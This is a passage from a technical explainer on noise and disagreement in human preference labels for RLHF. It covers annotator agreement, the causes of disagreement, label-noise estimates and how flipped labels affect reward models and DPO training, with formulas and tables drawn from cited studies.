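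The HelpSteer2 figure of 0.389 comes from subtracting one answer's rating from the other's, while the raw figure of 0.489 comes from direct choices on much the same material. This suggests that annotators agree somewhat more when they choose directly, whereas Dsouza and Kovatchev found the two methods nearly equal. The comparison is imperfect because the two scales differ and Nvidia's annotators chose immediately after rating both answers.

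### From agreement to accuracy

Under strong assumptions, an agreement rate implies a level of accuracy. Suppose every pair has one right label, and two annotators are each right with probability p, independently of each other. Both are right with probability p². Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², and because there are only two labels, they then agree on the wrong one. So:

agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)²

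If annotators do better than chance, solving for p gives:

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement rate − 1)) / 2

If annotators are equally accurate and err independently, an agreement rate of 73% means that each is right about 84% of the time, and a rate of 63% means about 75.5%. Near chance, a small change in agreement corresponds to a large change in accuracy. Annotators who are right 60% of the time agree on only 52% of pairs. Unanimity also becomes less likely as the group grows. Four annotators who are each right 84% of the time would be unanimous on only half of all pairs, which helps to explain why so many MultiPref pairs contain a disagreement.

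Anthropic's 63% agreement rate is harder to interpret because it compares researchers with crowdworkers, and the two groups may not be equally accurate. If researchers are right with probability p and crowdworkers with probability q, they agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers would have been right 66% of the time. That figure falls to 63% if the researchers were always right.

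Anthropic suspected that the roughly 320 items behind this figure were a poor sample, because its reward model also did several percentage points worse on them than on the full test set. The largest reward model, trained to predict crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. One possible reason is that crowdworkers made random mistakes, which largely average out when a model learns from many of their choices.

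Shared biases make these accuracy estimates too high. Suppose every annotator prefers a confident but false answer on one pair in ten, while their errors on the other pairs are independent. An overall agreement rate of 73% then means 70% agreement on those other pairs, where each annotator is right about 82% of the time. Accuracy across all pairs is therefore about 73%, below the 84% estimated by assuming that all errors are independent. Anthropic's crowdworkers had a similar weakness. The company didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work.

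The estimates overstate annotator error when people have real differences of opinion. If 84% of people prefer one poem and 16% prefer the other, two people chosen at random will agree 73% of the time, even if everyone reports their own taste accurately. The formula would count the minority as mistaken. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the disagreements they examined to individual preferences and unclear prompts rather than annotator error.

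### The same annotator on another day

Asking an annotator the same question twice helps to distinguish a stable difference of opinion from a passing one. An annotator with an unusual but settled taste should give the same answer again, while one who was careless or undecided often won't.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared two answers to a query on a five-point scale, from one being "much better" to the other being "much better". Ten of them returned after three days to judge 75 of the same comparisons, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time.

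If every choice were simply between two answers, the formula above would imply that people expressed their settled preference about 80% of the time. Two people with identical tastes and this much inconsistency would agree on 68% of pairs. That is close to the table's agreement rates for different people, so momentary indecision could account for much of the apparent difference between annotators.

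The study is too small to establish this. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, chance could shift the result by about 11 percentage points either way. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been to or from a tie. And people may still remember a choice three days later, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

Other evidence suggests that individual annotators are inconsistent. The students who judged the same items in two formats often gave answers that did not match, although Dsouza and Kovatchev found outright reversals on only 12% of items. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that individual annotators in the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets often gave conflicting scores to similar prompts.

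### Close pairs and expert annotators

Agreement depends heavily on how different the answers are. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the most difficult comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, repeated judgements showed that choices of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on choices of "much better". Anthropic likewise excluded comparisons in which crowdworkers expressed the weakest available preference.

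Better models can make the annotators' task harder. Anthropic's reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices with 74% accuracy on comparisons from the company's starting model, 70% on those from a version that generated several answers and showed the highest-scoring one, and 67% on those from models already trained with RLHF. These figures measure how often the reward model agreed with crowdworkers rather than how often crowdworkers agreed with each other, but Anthropic concluded that better answers were harder to tell apart. A developer who repeatedly collects comparisons from its latest model may therefore see agreement fall even if the annotators are as careful as before.

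There is less evidence on whether experts agree more than other annotators. HelpSteer3-Preference used people with relevant degrees for science and mathematics, software engineers for code, and fluent speakers for other languages. Wang and colleagues report the following kappas:

| Subset | Pairs | Requirement for annotators | Weighted kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | Standard | 0.896 |
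| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | Relevant degree | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | Software engineering experience | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Language fluency | 0.857 |

The specialists in science and code agreed with each other about as much as the general annotators did. Their tasks may have been harder, in which case equal agreement would be a good result, but the filtering removed the disagreements that could have revealed a difference between the groups. The lower agreement among multilingual annotators may have little to do with skill. They came from a separate company, Translated, and their judgements clustered around "no preference", while Scale AI's annotators mostly gave clear preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced answers of similar quality.

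Comparisons between groups are also inconclusive. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, highly educated staff who had gone through several rounds of training agreed with the public 70% of the time, but that doesn't show which group judged better. MultiPref gave every pair to two people with graduate degrees in the subject and two ordinary crowdworkers, and its overall kappa is the lowest in the main table.

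Screening annotators doesn't necessarily raise agreement. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These annotators agreed 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. By the formula, that would mean accuracy of 87% for the unscreened group and 84% for the screened group. But the test selected people for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and for skill at spotting harmful content, and annotators who notice more potential problems in an answer may have more to disagree about.

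### Estimates of label noise

Some researchers try to estimate label noise without asking anyone to judge the answers again. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, published such estimates for five public datasets in May 2026:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Items | Flagged items | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
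| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People, on online forums | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

The estimates come from Cleanlab, an open-source program for finding suspicious labels. It uses a classifier's predicted probability for each possible label, normally on items that weren't in the classifier's training data, and flags an item when the classifier confidently predicts a label other than the recorded one. Pan and colleagues divided the number of flagged items by the total, so their percentages measure disagreement with a model. A flag may reflect an annotator's mistake, a classifier error, or a preference that most people don't share.

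The HH-RLHF figure may also count correct labels as errors. Anthropic's paper describes about 162,000 comparisons, roughly half the number of items in the table. Pan and colleagues appear to have treated each answer as a separate item, labelled either chosen or rejected, which fits their method of scoring answers one at a time. But "rejected" only means that the annotator preferred the other answer. A sound answer about garlic and colds can lose to an even better one. A classifier that sees only the losing answer can reasonably predict that it was chosen, so Cleanlab may flag the correct label.

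This may also explain much of the difference between datasets. For HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, Pan and colleagues used a score for each answer, such as its helpfulness or the severity of its harm, which a classifier can reasonably predict from the answer alone. HH-RLHF and SHP record preferences between answers, which are much harder to predict without seeing both. The estimate of almost 48% for SHP may be mainly a result of the classifier barely being able to predict its labels.

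A low estimate doesn't prove that labels are accurate either. If annotators consistently favour answers with lists, a classifier can learn that habit and flag none of the resulting labels. The 3.58% estimate for HelpSteer also looks low given that annotators took opposite sides on 24% of pairs in its successor, HelpSteer2.

Anthropic's own agreement figure gives another rough estimate of the error rate in HH-RLHF. If crowdworkers and researchers were equally accurate, their 63% agreement would mean that about a quarter of the crowdworkers' labels were wrong. If the researchers were always right, 37% would be wrong, close to the Cleanlab estimate. But this calculation also counts every difference of opinion as an error, so the similarity doesn't confirm that this many labels are wrong.

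## Why annotators disagree

Suppose one annotator picks the cautious garlic answer and another picks the endorsement. The record shows that they disagreed but not why. At least five causes could produce these two labels, and each requires a different test.

| Cause | Why someone might pick the endorsement | A test |
|---|---|---|
| A slip or a lack of knowledge | They clicked the wrong button, or they believe garlic cures colds | Compare the label with a trusted answer |
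| No real preference | They don't mind which answer wins, but the form requires a choice | Repeat the item later, or add a "no preference" option |
| A preference made up on the spot | They noticed its friendly tone today and might notice its overconfidence tomorrow | Change the wording or the order without changing the meaning |
| A different reading of the criterion | They took "better" to mean more encouraging | Ask what they took the word to mean, define it, and see whether they still disagree |
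| A lasting difference in values or needs | They have always wanted short, confident answers | Check that the choice survives the other tests and fits their choices on related items |

If the only test is whether an annotator repeats a label, a false belief can look like a settled preference. Annotators usually correct a slip when they look again, but one with a false belief about garlic will give the same wrong label every time.

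### What disputed pairs look like

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues read through pairs on which annotators had taken opposite sides and sorted the apparent reasons into ten categories:

| Source of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other plays the part | 20% | 22% |
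| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists or headings in a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to describe ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| The model's abilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
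| Answering or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to reject a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | A false claim about a mathematical algorithm | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one pair can have several sources of disagreement. Errors in the answers can cause disagreement because annotators may miss them or differ on how serious they are. But length, format and unclear tasks are more common sources than errors in MultiPref, and length is by far the most common in both datasets.

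These categories are the researchers' interpretations. Three of them classified the same 50 pairs from each dataset and reached kappas of 0.59 and 0.58, so they often disagreed about the reasons too. A large difference in length doesn't prove that length caused the disagreement. The list also has no category for annotators who had no preference and just picked an answer.

In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), Yeh, Wang and colleagues had three members of their lab relabel 160 pairs from HH-RLHF. The three could also mark both answers as good or both as bad, options the original annotators did not have. By majority vote, they reversed the original label on 25% of the pairs and judged both answers bad on another 25%. In one pair where both were judged bad, a user planning a burglary asks whether to go late at night, and both answers offer advice.

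Yeh and colleagues then examined why their own three annotators disagreed. They attributed 37% of the disagreement to different thresholds, such as how unhelpful an answer must be to count as bad. Another 29% came from different criteria, and 28% from subjective questions, such as what to see in San Diego. Only 2% came from clear mistakes.

That 2% is not an estimate of the error rate in HH-RLHF. Three careful people will usually agree about an obvious mistake, so the labels they reversed would include most such mistakes. In one example, a user says board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other suggestions. The original annotator chose an answer in which the assistant claimed to be an expert on board games over one that suggested dancing and cooking together.

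### Room for judgement in the criteria

Even annotators who accept the same principles may rank them differently. Suppose a user reports feeling tired and having trouble concentrating. A good answer should be accurate, refer the user to a doctor if necessary, and avoid causing needless alarm. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) uses a similar example to show that the preferred answer depends on which aim the annotator puts first. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) compares the annotator's task to legal interpretation, because an annotator has to decide what vague principles mean in a particular case and which takes priority.

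Buyl and colleagues tried to measure how much is left to annotators' judgement. They asked GPT-4o to compare pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF against 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and to say which answer each principle favoured, if either. The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs. On the rest, they either favoured the same answer or favoured neither.

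When the principles favoured the same response, human annotators chose the other one 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues' term for these labels, "arbitrary", is too strong, because the annotators may have cared about something outside the 21 principles, or GPT-4o may have misapplied one. The language model DeepSeek-V3 chose the other response 15.6% of the time in HH-RLHF. GPT-4o did so less than 1% of the time, but it was being compared with its own judgements.

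When principles conflicted, labels in HH-RLHF were most often consistent with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked low, which makes sense in data about avoiding harm. No principle took priority every time. Because the analysis pools all the annotators, it can't show whether different people had different priorities or the same people changed theirs from one pair to the next.

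### Answers without a settled preference

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have worked hard on combining labels without first asking whether those labels record preferences at all. The argument is based on survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with the answers they had given months earlier. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Later research suggests that people do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that results change greatly when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

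People also form preferences while answering a survey. They choose differently when it describes a 90% survival rate than when it describes a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. "Helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another, and practical to a third.

Ghafouri and colleagues don't claim that all labels are like this. They expect stable choices when one answer is clearly better, and are more concerned about judgements that involve values or unfamiliar subjects. They divide responses into four types:

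- A non-attitude contains no information about what the person values. They would exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference depends on whatever stood out at the time. It contains some information, but the developer should improve the question and interpret the response cautiously.
- A measurement artifact comes from a problem with the task, such as a confusing scale. The developer should fix the task or screen the annotators.
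- A genuine preference is suitable for training, even if the person hasn't fully settled it.

To tell these apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the two answers, or compare responses to different items that involve the same value. They suggest treating scores within about 15 points of each other on a scale of 0 to 100 as consistent. An annotator who consistently misreads a term, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "informative", will pass all four checks, so the developer also needs interviews or a statistical comparison of how different groups respond to the same items.

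The first check used PRISM, where some people had scored near-identical items more than once. There were 136 pairs in which the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points. But only 65 of those pairs involved identical answers, and a person can reasonably score different answers differently. Requiring the answers to come from the same model left 44 cases, with an average gap of 35 points.

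The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the prompt.

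The 44 cases don't show how common each type is, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores. The classification also depended on whether they could imagine a preference behind the scores, so all 18 cases involving greetings and similar content were classified as non-attitudes. But PRISM participants could score several answers at once, so some of these scores may instead have depended on the other answers on the screen.

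Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether rewording a prompt changed people's ratings in PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent and four pairs in which one prompt was worse. On the equivalent pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. On the other four pairs, people rated the milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases.

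A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the annotators may not have agreed. They gave the two reactor prompts average scores of 79.6 and 64.7. Random inconsistency tends to average out, so many annotators were probably reacting to the same difference in wording, whether or not it should have mattered.

### What the consistency filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects the combined labels. For this they grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

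inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance in a random selection of that person's ratings

Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts an average of 13.19 points more harmful than the other annotators did. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points and flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts.

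The 13 points are the gap between the two halves of the group. If each half supplied the same number of ratings, removing one half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The flipped labels come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt. The detailed results list 17 flips when only the more consistent half judged and 11 when only the less consistent half did, with no explanation of how these counts lead to 18.6%.

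Filtering by this ratio may also remove careful annotators. Suppose one person rates five privacy prompts at 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90 according to what each one asks for, and uses the same range for five prompts about weapons. Their ratings vary as much within each theme as overall, so their ratio is about 1 and the filter could remove them. Another person gives every privacy prompt 20 and every weapons prompt 90. The filter would keep this person because their ratio is zero, although they may have considered only the topic.

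Filtering by the ratio could also remove people whose values really differ. Someone who believes that most questions on a sensitive theme are harmless and only a few are dangerous would give ratings that are lower on average and vary more within the theme, which matches the pattern Ghafouri and colleagues found. Filtering by repeated items would avoid this problem, because a person who draws fine distinctions can still give the same prompt the same score twice. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by the ratio would produce better reward models.

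### One score for a divided population

A standard reward model gives an answer the same score no matter who is asking. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what happens when labels depend on hidden context, which is anything that affects the annotator's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the annotator's income, their mood, or the instructions they followed.

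Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are from wealthier families and find the information slightly annoying, so they lose 1 each. The other 20% gain 10 each. Showing the information has an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80% of users choose the version without it, so the Bradley-Terry formula scores the version with the information 1.39 lower than the version without it. The scores would be the same if low-income students gained 1,000 each, because a choice doesn't record how much it matters to the person making it. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

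With more than two answers, the reward model doesn't always side with the majority either. If the data are unlimited and cover all pairs equally, it ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that here means the average probability of beating another answer. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and B to C, while 40% prefer B to C and C to A:

| Answer | Choices won in comparisons with the other two | Average |
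|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B gets the highest score, even though most people prefer A to both B and C. Without C in the data, A would win. This voting rule can also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, for instance by ranking a strong rival to their favourite last.

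Random error does less damage. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if every answer has the same kind of independent noise, a reward model with enough data still ranks the answers by average benefit.

Reward models also tend to score one answer well above the other when annotators disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 ratings. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, and by 1.34 when each answer had at least one strong supporter. For pairs that most annotators considered tied, the gap was 0.86. A policy trained on these scores would be rewarded almost as strongly for following one side of a dispute as for following a consensus.

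Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the reward model gives each answer a mean score μ and a spread σ:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. A large spread suggests that hidden context affects how people judge the answer.

The HH-RLHF dataset combines labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into unsafe behaviour. Another model predicted a range of scores for each answer and ranked answers by a score near the bottom of that range. It preferred the harmful answer for 13.4% of the prompts, but its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

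Zhang and colleagues trained similar models to recognise disputed pairs. Given one disputed pair and one on which annotators agreed, the models ranked the disputed pair as more contentious 58% to 65% of the time. Ordinary reward models did so slightly less often than the 50% expected by chance. The trained models did better, but they are still too unreliable to identify individual disputes with confidence.

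### The same split from two different causes

Suppose a user who has lost a parent asks for comfort, and annotators compare a secular answer with a religious one. Of 1,000 annotators, 600 choose the secular answer and 400 the religious one, and all of them would make the same choice again.

Another user asks a difficult question about tax law and gets two answers, one right and one wrong. All 1,000 annotators want the right answer, but each has only a 60% chance of recognising it, so they also split about 600 to 400.

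The labels look the same in both cases. Two randomly chosen annotators agree 52% of the time, and fitting the Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of 0.41 between the scores.

For the tax question, the developer should collect more labels or hire a tax expert. If errors are independent, a majority of five annotators will be right 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 will be right 85% of the time. For the bereaved user, more votes only make the secular answer more certain to win. It would be better to ask what kind of comfort the user wants, or to offer both. Doing the same for the tax question would give some users the wrong answer because they seem to prefer it.

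Asking the same annotators again can separate the two cases, because their choices about grief would stay the same while many of their choices about tax would change. But this works only if the tax errors are independent each time. If 400 people share a lasting misconception about tax law, they will be as consistent as the people who want religious comfort. The developer then needs a trusted answer to compare with theirs, or at least the annotators' reasons.

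### Representing disagreement or testing it first

Pluralistic training methods are designed to preserve differences between people. A developer can predict a range of scores, adapt the reward model to individual users, or train the policy to cover several points of view. These methods are most justified when the differences are lasting and the same people would repeatedly lose a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluation needs to change too. The language model they used as a judge picked a winner on 73.8% of disputed MultiPref pairs, about as often as on pairs where annotators agreed. A model that asks for clarification or follows a consistent policy on refusals can therefore lose points for a reasonable choice.

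Ghafouri and colleagues reply that these methods assume there is a preference to represent. A reward model adapted to the person who scored a greeting at 10, 50 and 100 would fit noise. They accept that some variation is informative, since someone who chooses A 75% of the time probably has a weak preference for it. But they doubt that a more elaborate statistical model of noise is enough, because a missing preference and a misunderstood question need different remedies. They also argue that errors may not average out, because inconsistency is linked to lower harm ratings. That evidence is weaker if their ratio penalises people for drawing distinctions.

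By their estimate, testing for validity by repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements at $0.50 each would add only $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeated judgements would also fill a gap in the evidence. The labels that Zhang and colleagues studied show that people disagree, but not whether each person would make the same choice again. The repeated scores in PRISM show that some people change their minds, but those 44 cases were selected for inconsistency. A dataset would need several annotators per pair, and some repeated judgements from each annotator, to show how much disagreement is stable.

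A chatbot can learn about some differences in need by asking users, without inferring them from preference labels. The college chatbot could ask students about their family's income before deciding whether to mention the Pell Grant.

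## What label errors do to the trained model

A model trained on a preference dataset with a fifth of its labels reversed at random still learns the right preferences, but more weakly. If annotators keep making the same mistake, the model can learn the wrong preference, and more labels make that outcome more certain. Most experiments on label noise use random reversals, so their results don't apply directly to human error.

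### Random flips

Let p be the probability that annotators really prefer answer A to answer B, and let η be the flip rate, the share of labels that chance reverses. A recorded choice of A is either a true choice of A that survived or a true choice of B that flipped:

recorded probability = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p

When the preference probability p is 0.9 and the flip rate η is 0.2, the recorded probability is 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a score gap of 2.20, and 0.74 to a gap of 1.05. The gap shrinks by about half, but the preferred response still scores higher, as it does at any flip rate below 0.5.

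Label errors shrink the gap most for strong preferences. At the same flip rate, a 55% preference becomes 53%, and its gap falls from 0.20 to 0.12. A 99% preference becomes 79%, and its gap falls from 4.60 to 1.35. The reward model therefore loses much of the difference between "slightly better" and "much better". The policy also stays closer to the reference model, as if the developer had raised the penalty β. Lowering β can offset the overall shrinkage, but it can't restore the lost differences between gaps.

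Flips also make labels less informative. For a close pair, they multiply A's lead over 50% by 1 − 2η. Random error in a measured share falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the number needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)². The table shows how many labels it takes before a true 55% preference is two standard errors above 50%, a common threshold for telling a real lead from chance.

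| Flip rate | Recorded preference | Labels needed | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 400 | 1 |
| 10% | 54% | 625 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 53% | 1,111 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 52% | 2,500 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 51% | 10,000 | 25 |

In practice, a reward model learns from many pairs that differ in similar ways rather than from 400 labels on one pair. Roughly the same multiple applies to the number of pairs.

### Errors in a consistent direction

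Human errors often favour one kind of answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists two common examples: longer answers look more helpful, and fluent wrong answers beat correct ones. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, allow for this with two error rates:

recorded probability = (1 − ε₀)p + ε₁(1 − p)

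Here ε₀ is the share of true choices of A that are recorded as B, and ε₁ is the share of true choices of B that are recorded as A. Suppose that 60% of annotators would prefer the accurate answer A if they checked the facts, and 40% would still prefer the more fluent answer B. If a confident tone misleads 30% of the first group into choosing B (ε₀ = 0.3) and nobody in the second group errs (ε₁ = 0), then 18% of the labels are wrong and only 42% favour A, so the labels rank B above A.

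More labels make this worse, because the chance that most of them favour A by luck falls from about one in five with 25 labels to practically zero with 1,000. A reward model can also apply a consistent error to new prompts. A learned preference for confident wording affects its scores on both garlic and tax law, whereas a random flip on the garlic pair has no effect on how it scores answers about tax law.

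### Experiments with added noise

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measures how a policy deteriorates as label errors increase. To get labels they could treat as true, the researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and used its scores to decide which answer was better. A 770-million-parameter language model wrote the answers. The researchers introduced errors into the labels at rates from 5% to 50%, trained the smaller model on them with DPO, and counted how often the reward model scored the trained model's answers above the starting model's. They did this for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful dialogue.

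When the noise rate was below 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat its starting point at 45% noise and did worse only when the labels were completely random. This pattern fits the arithmetic above, in which raising the flip rate from 20% to 30% slightly more than doubles the number of labels needed, while raising it from 40% to 45% quadruples it.

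Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of label error: random flips, flips that were more likely on close pairs, and random error in each answer's score. All three did about the same harm at the same noise rate. But none of them favoured a particular kind of answer, so the experiment didn't test whether the direction of errors matters.

The team also tried to limit the damage by discarding pairs with close scores. This helped against both kinds of error that fall mainly on close pairs, even when the threshold removed more than half the data. It didn't help against random flips, which are just as common on clear pairs. The filter used the same reward model that defined the correct labels, an advantage no developer has. They also tried raising β, but this didn't help and sometimes hurt, which makes sense if noise has already weakened the signal.

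Gao and colleagues are also a source for the common estimate that 20% to 40% of preference pairs are noisy. Only one of the figures behind that estimate, 19% to 37%, describes human annotators judging text, while the others describe labels from reward models and language models.

The harm also depends on how easily the model can tell good answers from bad ones. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) treat a model's internal representations of two kinds of example as clusters. They prove that if the clusters are tight and far apart and there are enough examples, the error rate stays near zero until the flip rate approaches 50%. When the clusters are looser or closer together, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², the same factor as in the table.

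They tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on statements about personality traits, with between 0% and 50% of the labels reversed. In a dataset about willingness to make acausal trades (deals between parties that can't communicate), the clusters were 18.3 units apart, and accuracy held up until a fairly large share of the labels were reversed. Accuracy began to fall with far fewer labels reversed in a dataset about the desire to remove safety precautions, where the clusters were only 5.1 units apart. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the clusters in both datasets better and tolerated more noise, while a smaller model separated them less well and tolerated less.

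Im and Li's results suggest that a given error rate does more damage when the candidate answers are similar, as they tend to be when a developer collects comparisons from an already strong model. The study measured how well models recognised the preferred response, however, rather than the quality of the responses they generated.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) tested labels that contained a model's errors. It trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on a language model's internal activations and 500 labels from HH-RLHF. The probe then labelled up to 50,000 pairs, matching the original labels 57% to 62% of the time. DPO on the probe's labels gave better results than DPO on 1,000 original labels for four of five models, but worse results than DPO on 2,500 original labels for all five. If the probe's errors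 were random flips, its 50,000 labels would be worth between 1,000 and 2,900 original ones according to the formula. That is very close to the result, although the match may be partly luck because the probe's errors depend on what the answers contain.

Unlike human errors, injected flips favour no style of answer and are equally common on easy and difficult pairs. People make more mistakes when answers are close, long or technical. Some studies take their "true" labels from a reward model. Another language model can probably learn these labels more easily than human judgements, and any bias in the reward model counts as correct. Other studies add flips to human labels that already contain errors. If 25% of those labels are wrong, reversing a random 20% of all the labels makes 35% wrong, not 45%, because some of the flips correct existing errors.

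### Doubtful labels in HH-RLHF

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for label errors already present in HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders. For each pair of answers, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score and averaged the result across the models. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning that the rejected answer scored higher on average even though the models had trained on the opposite label.

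The average gap was a good predictor of whether the language model GPT-4's choice would match the label. GPT-4's choice matched the original label for 16.4% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest averages and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. For pairs with averages near zero, the figure was 54.4%, little better than chance. Some of those pairs have no clear winner. In one, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine, and both answers contain a question about what kind of running or programme the user has in mind.

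The researchers then ordered the data by average gap, split it into tenths, and trained new reward models on each tenth separately. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, models trained on the next two did about as well as guessing, and all the others did clearly better. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths turned them into useful training data. Softening the doubtful labels, so that the reward model treats them as less than certain, also helped.

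These corrections affected the policy too. With the original reward model and no penalty for moving away from the reference model, the policy began to drift rapidly and erratically late in training. With the corrected reward models, it moved away steadily. GPT-4 judged the resulting answers clearly better on prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour, but the improvement was smaller on ordinary requests. Each test used only 100 prompts.

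All ten reward models learned from the same annotators, so their vote would not correct a habit that most annotators shared. Flipping labels also lets the majority overrule everyone else. If most annotators prefer a secular answer about grief and a quarter prefer a religious one, the reward models may give the minority's labels a negative gap, and the correction would reverse sincere choices.

In the same study, the uncorrected reward model scored higher than the corrected ones on the original validation set, which had noisy labels. The researchers attribute this to the model having learned the noise. Its performance fluctuated much more on labels from GPT-4. A developer who tests only on held-out labels from the same annotators could therefore reject the better reward model.

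### Reward accuracy and the quality of the policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, but reinforcement learning depends on those distances. If a reward model ranks every answer correctly but gives them all nearly the same score, the scores provide little signal for changing the policy.

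In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) express this through reward variance (V), the spread of scores across the policy's own answers. They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3). Cutting V to an eighth doubles this minimum time.

To test the idea, they used a public reward model as the "true" reward and trained other reward models to match its choices. Some learned from answers written by the policy, some from answers in the UltraFeedback dataset, and some from a mixture. They also compressed the true reward's scores without changing their order. They put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing the spread of their scores.

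| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
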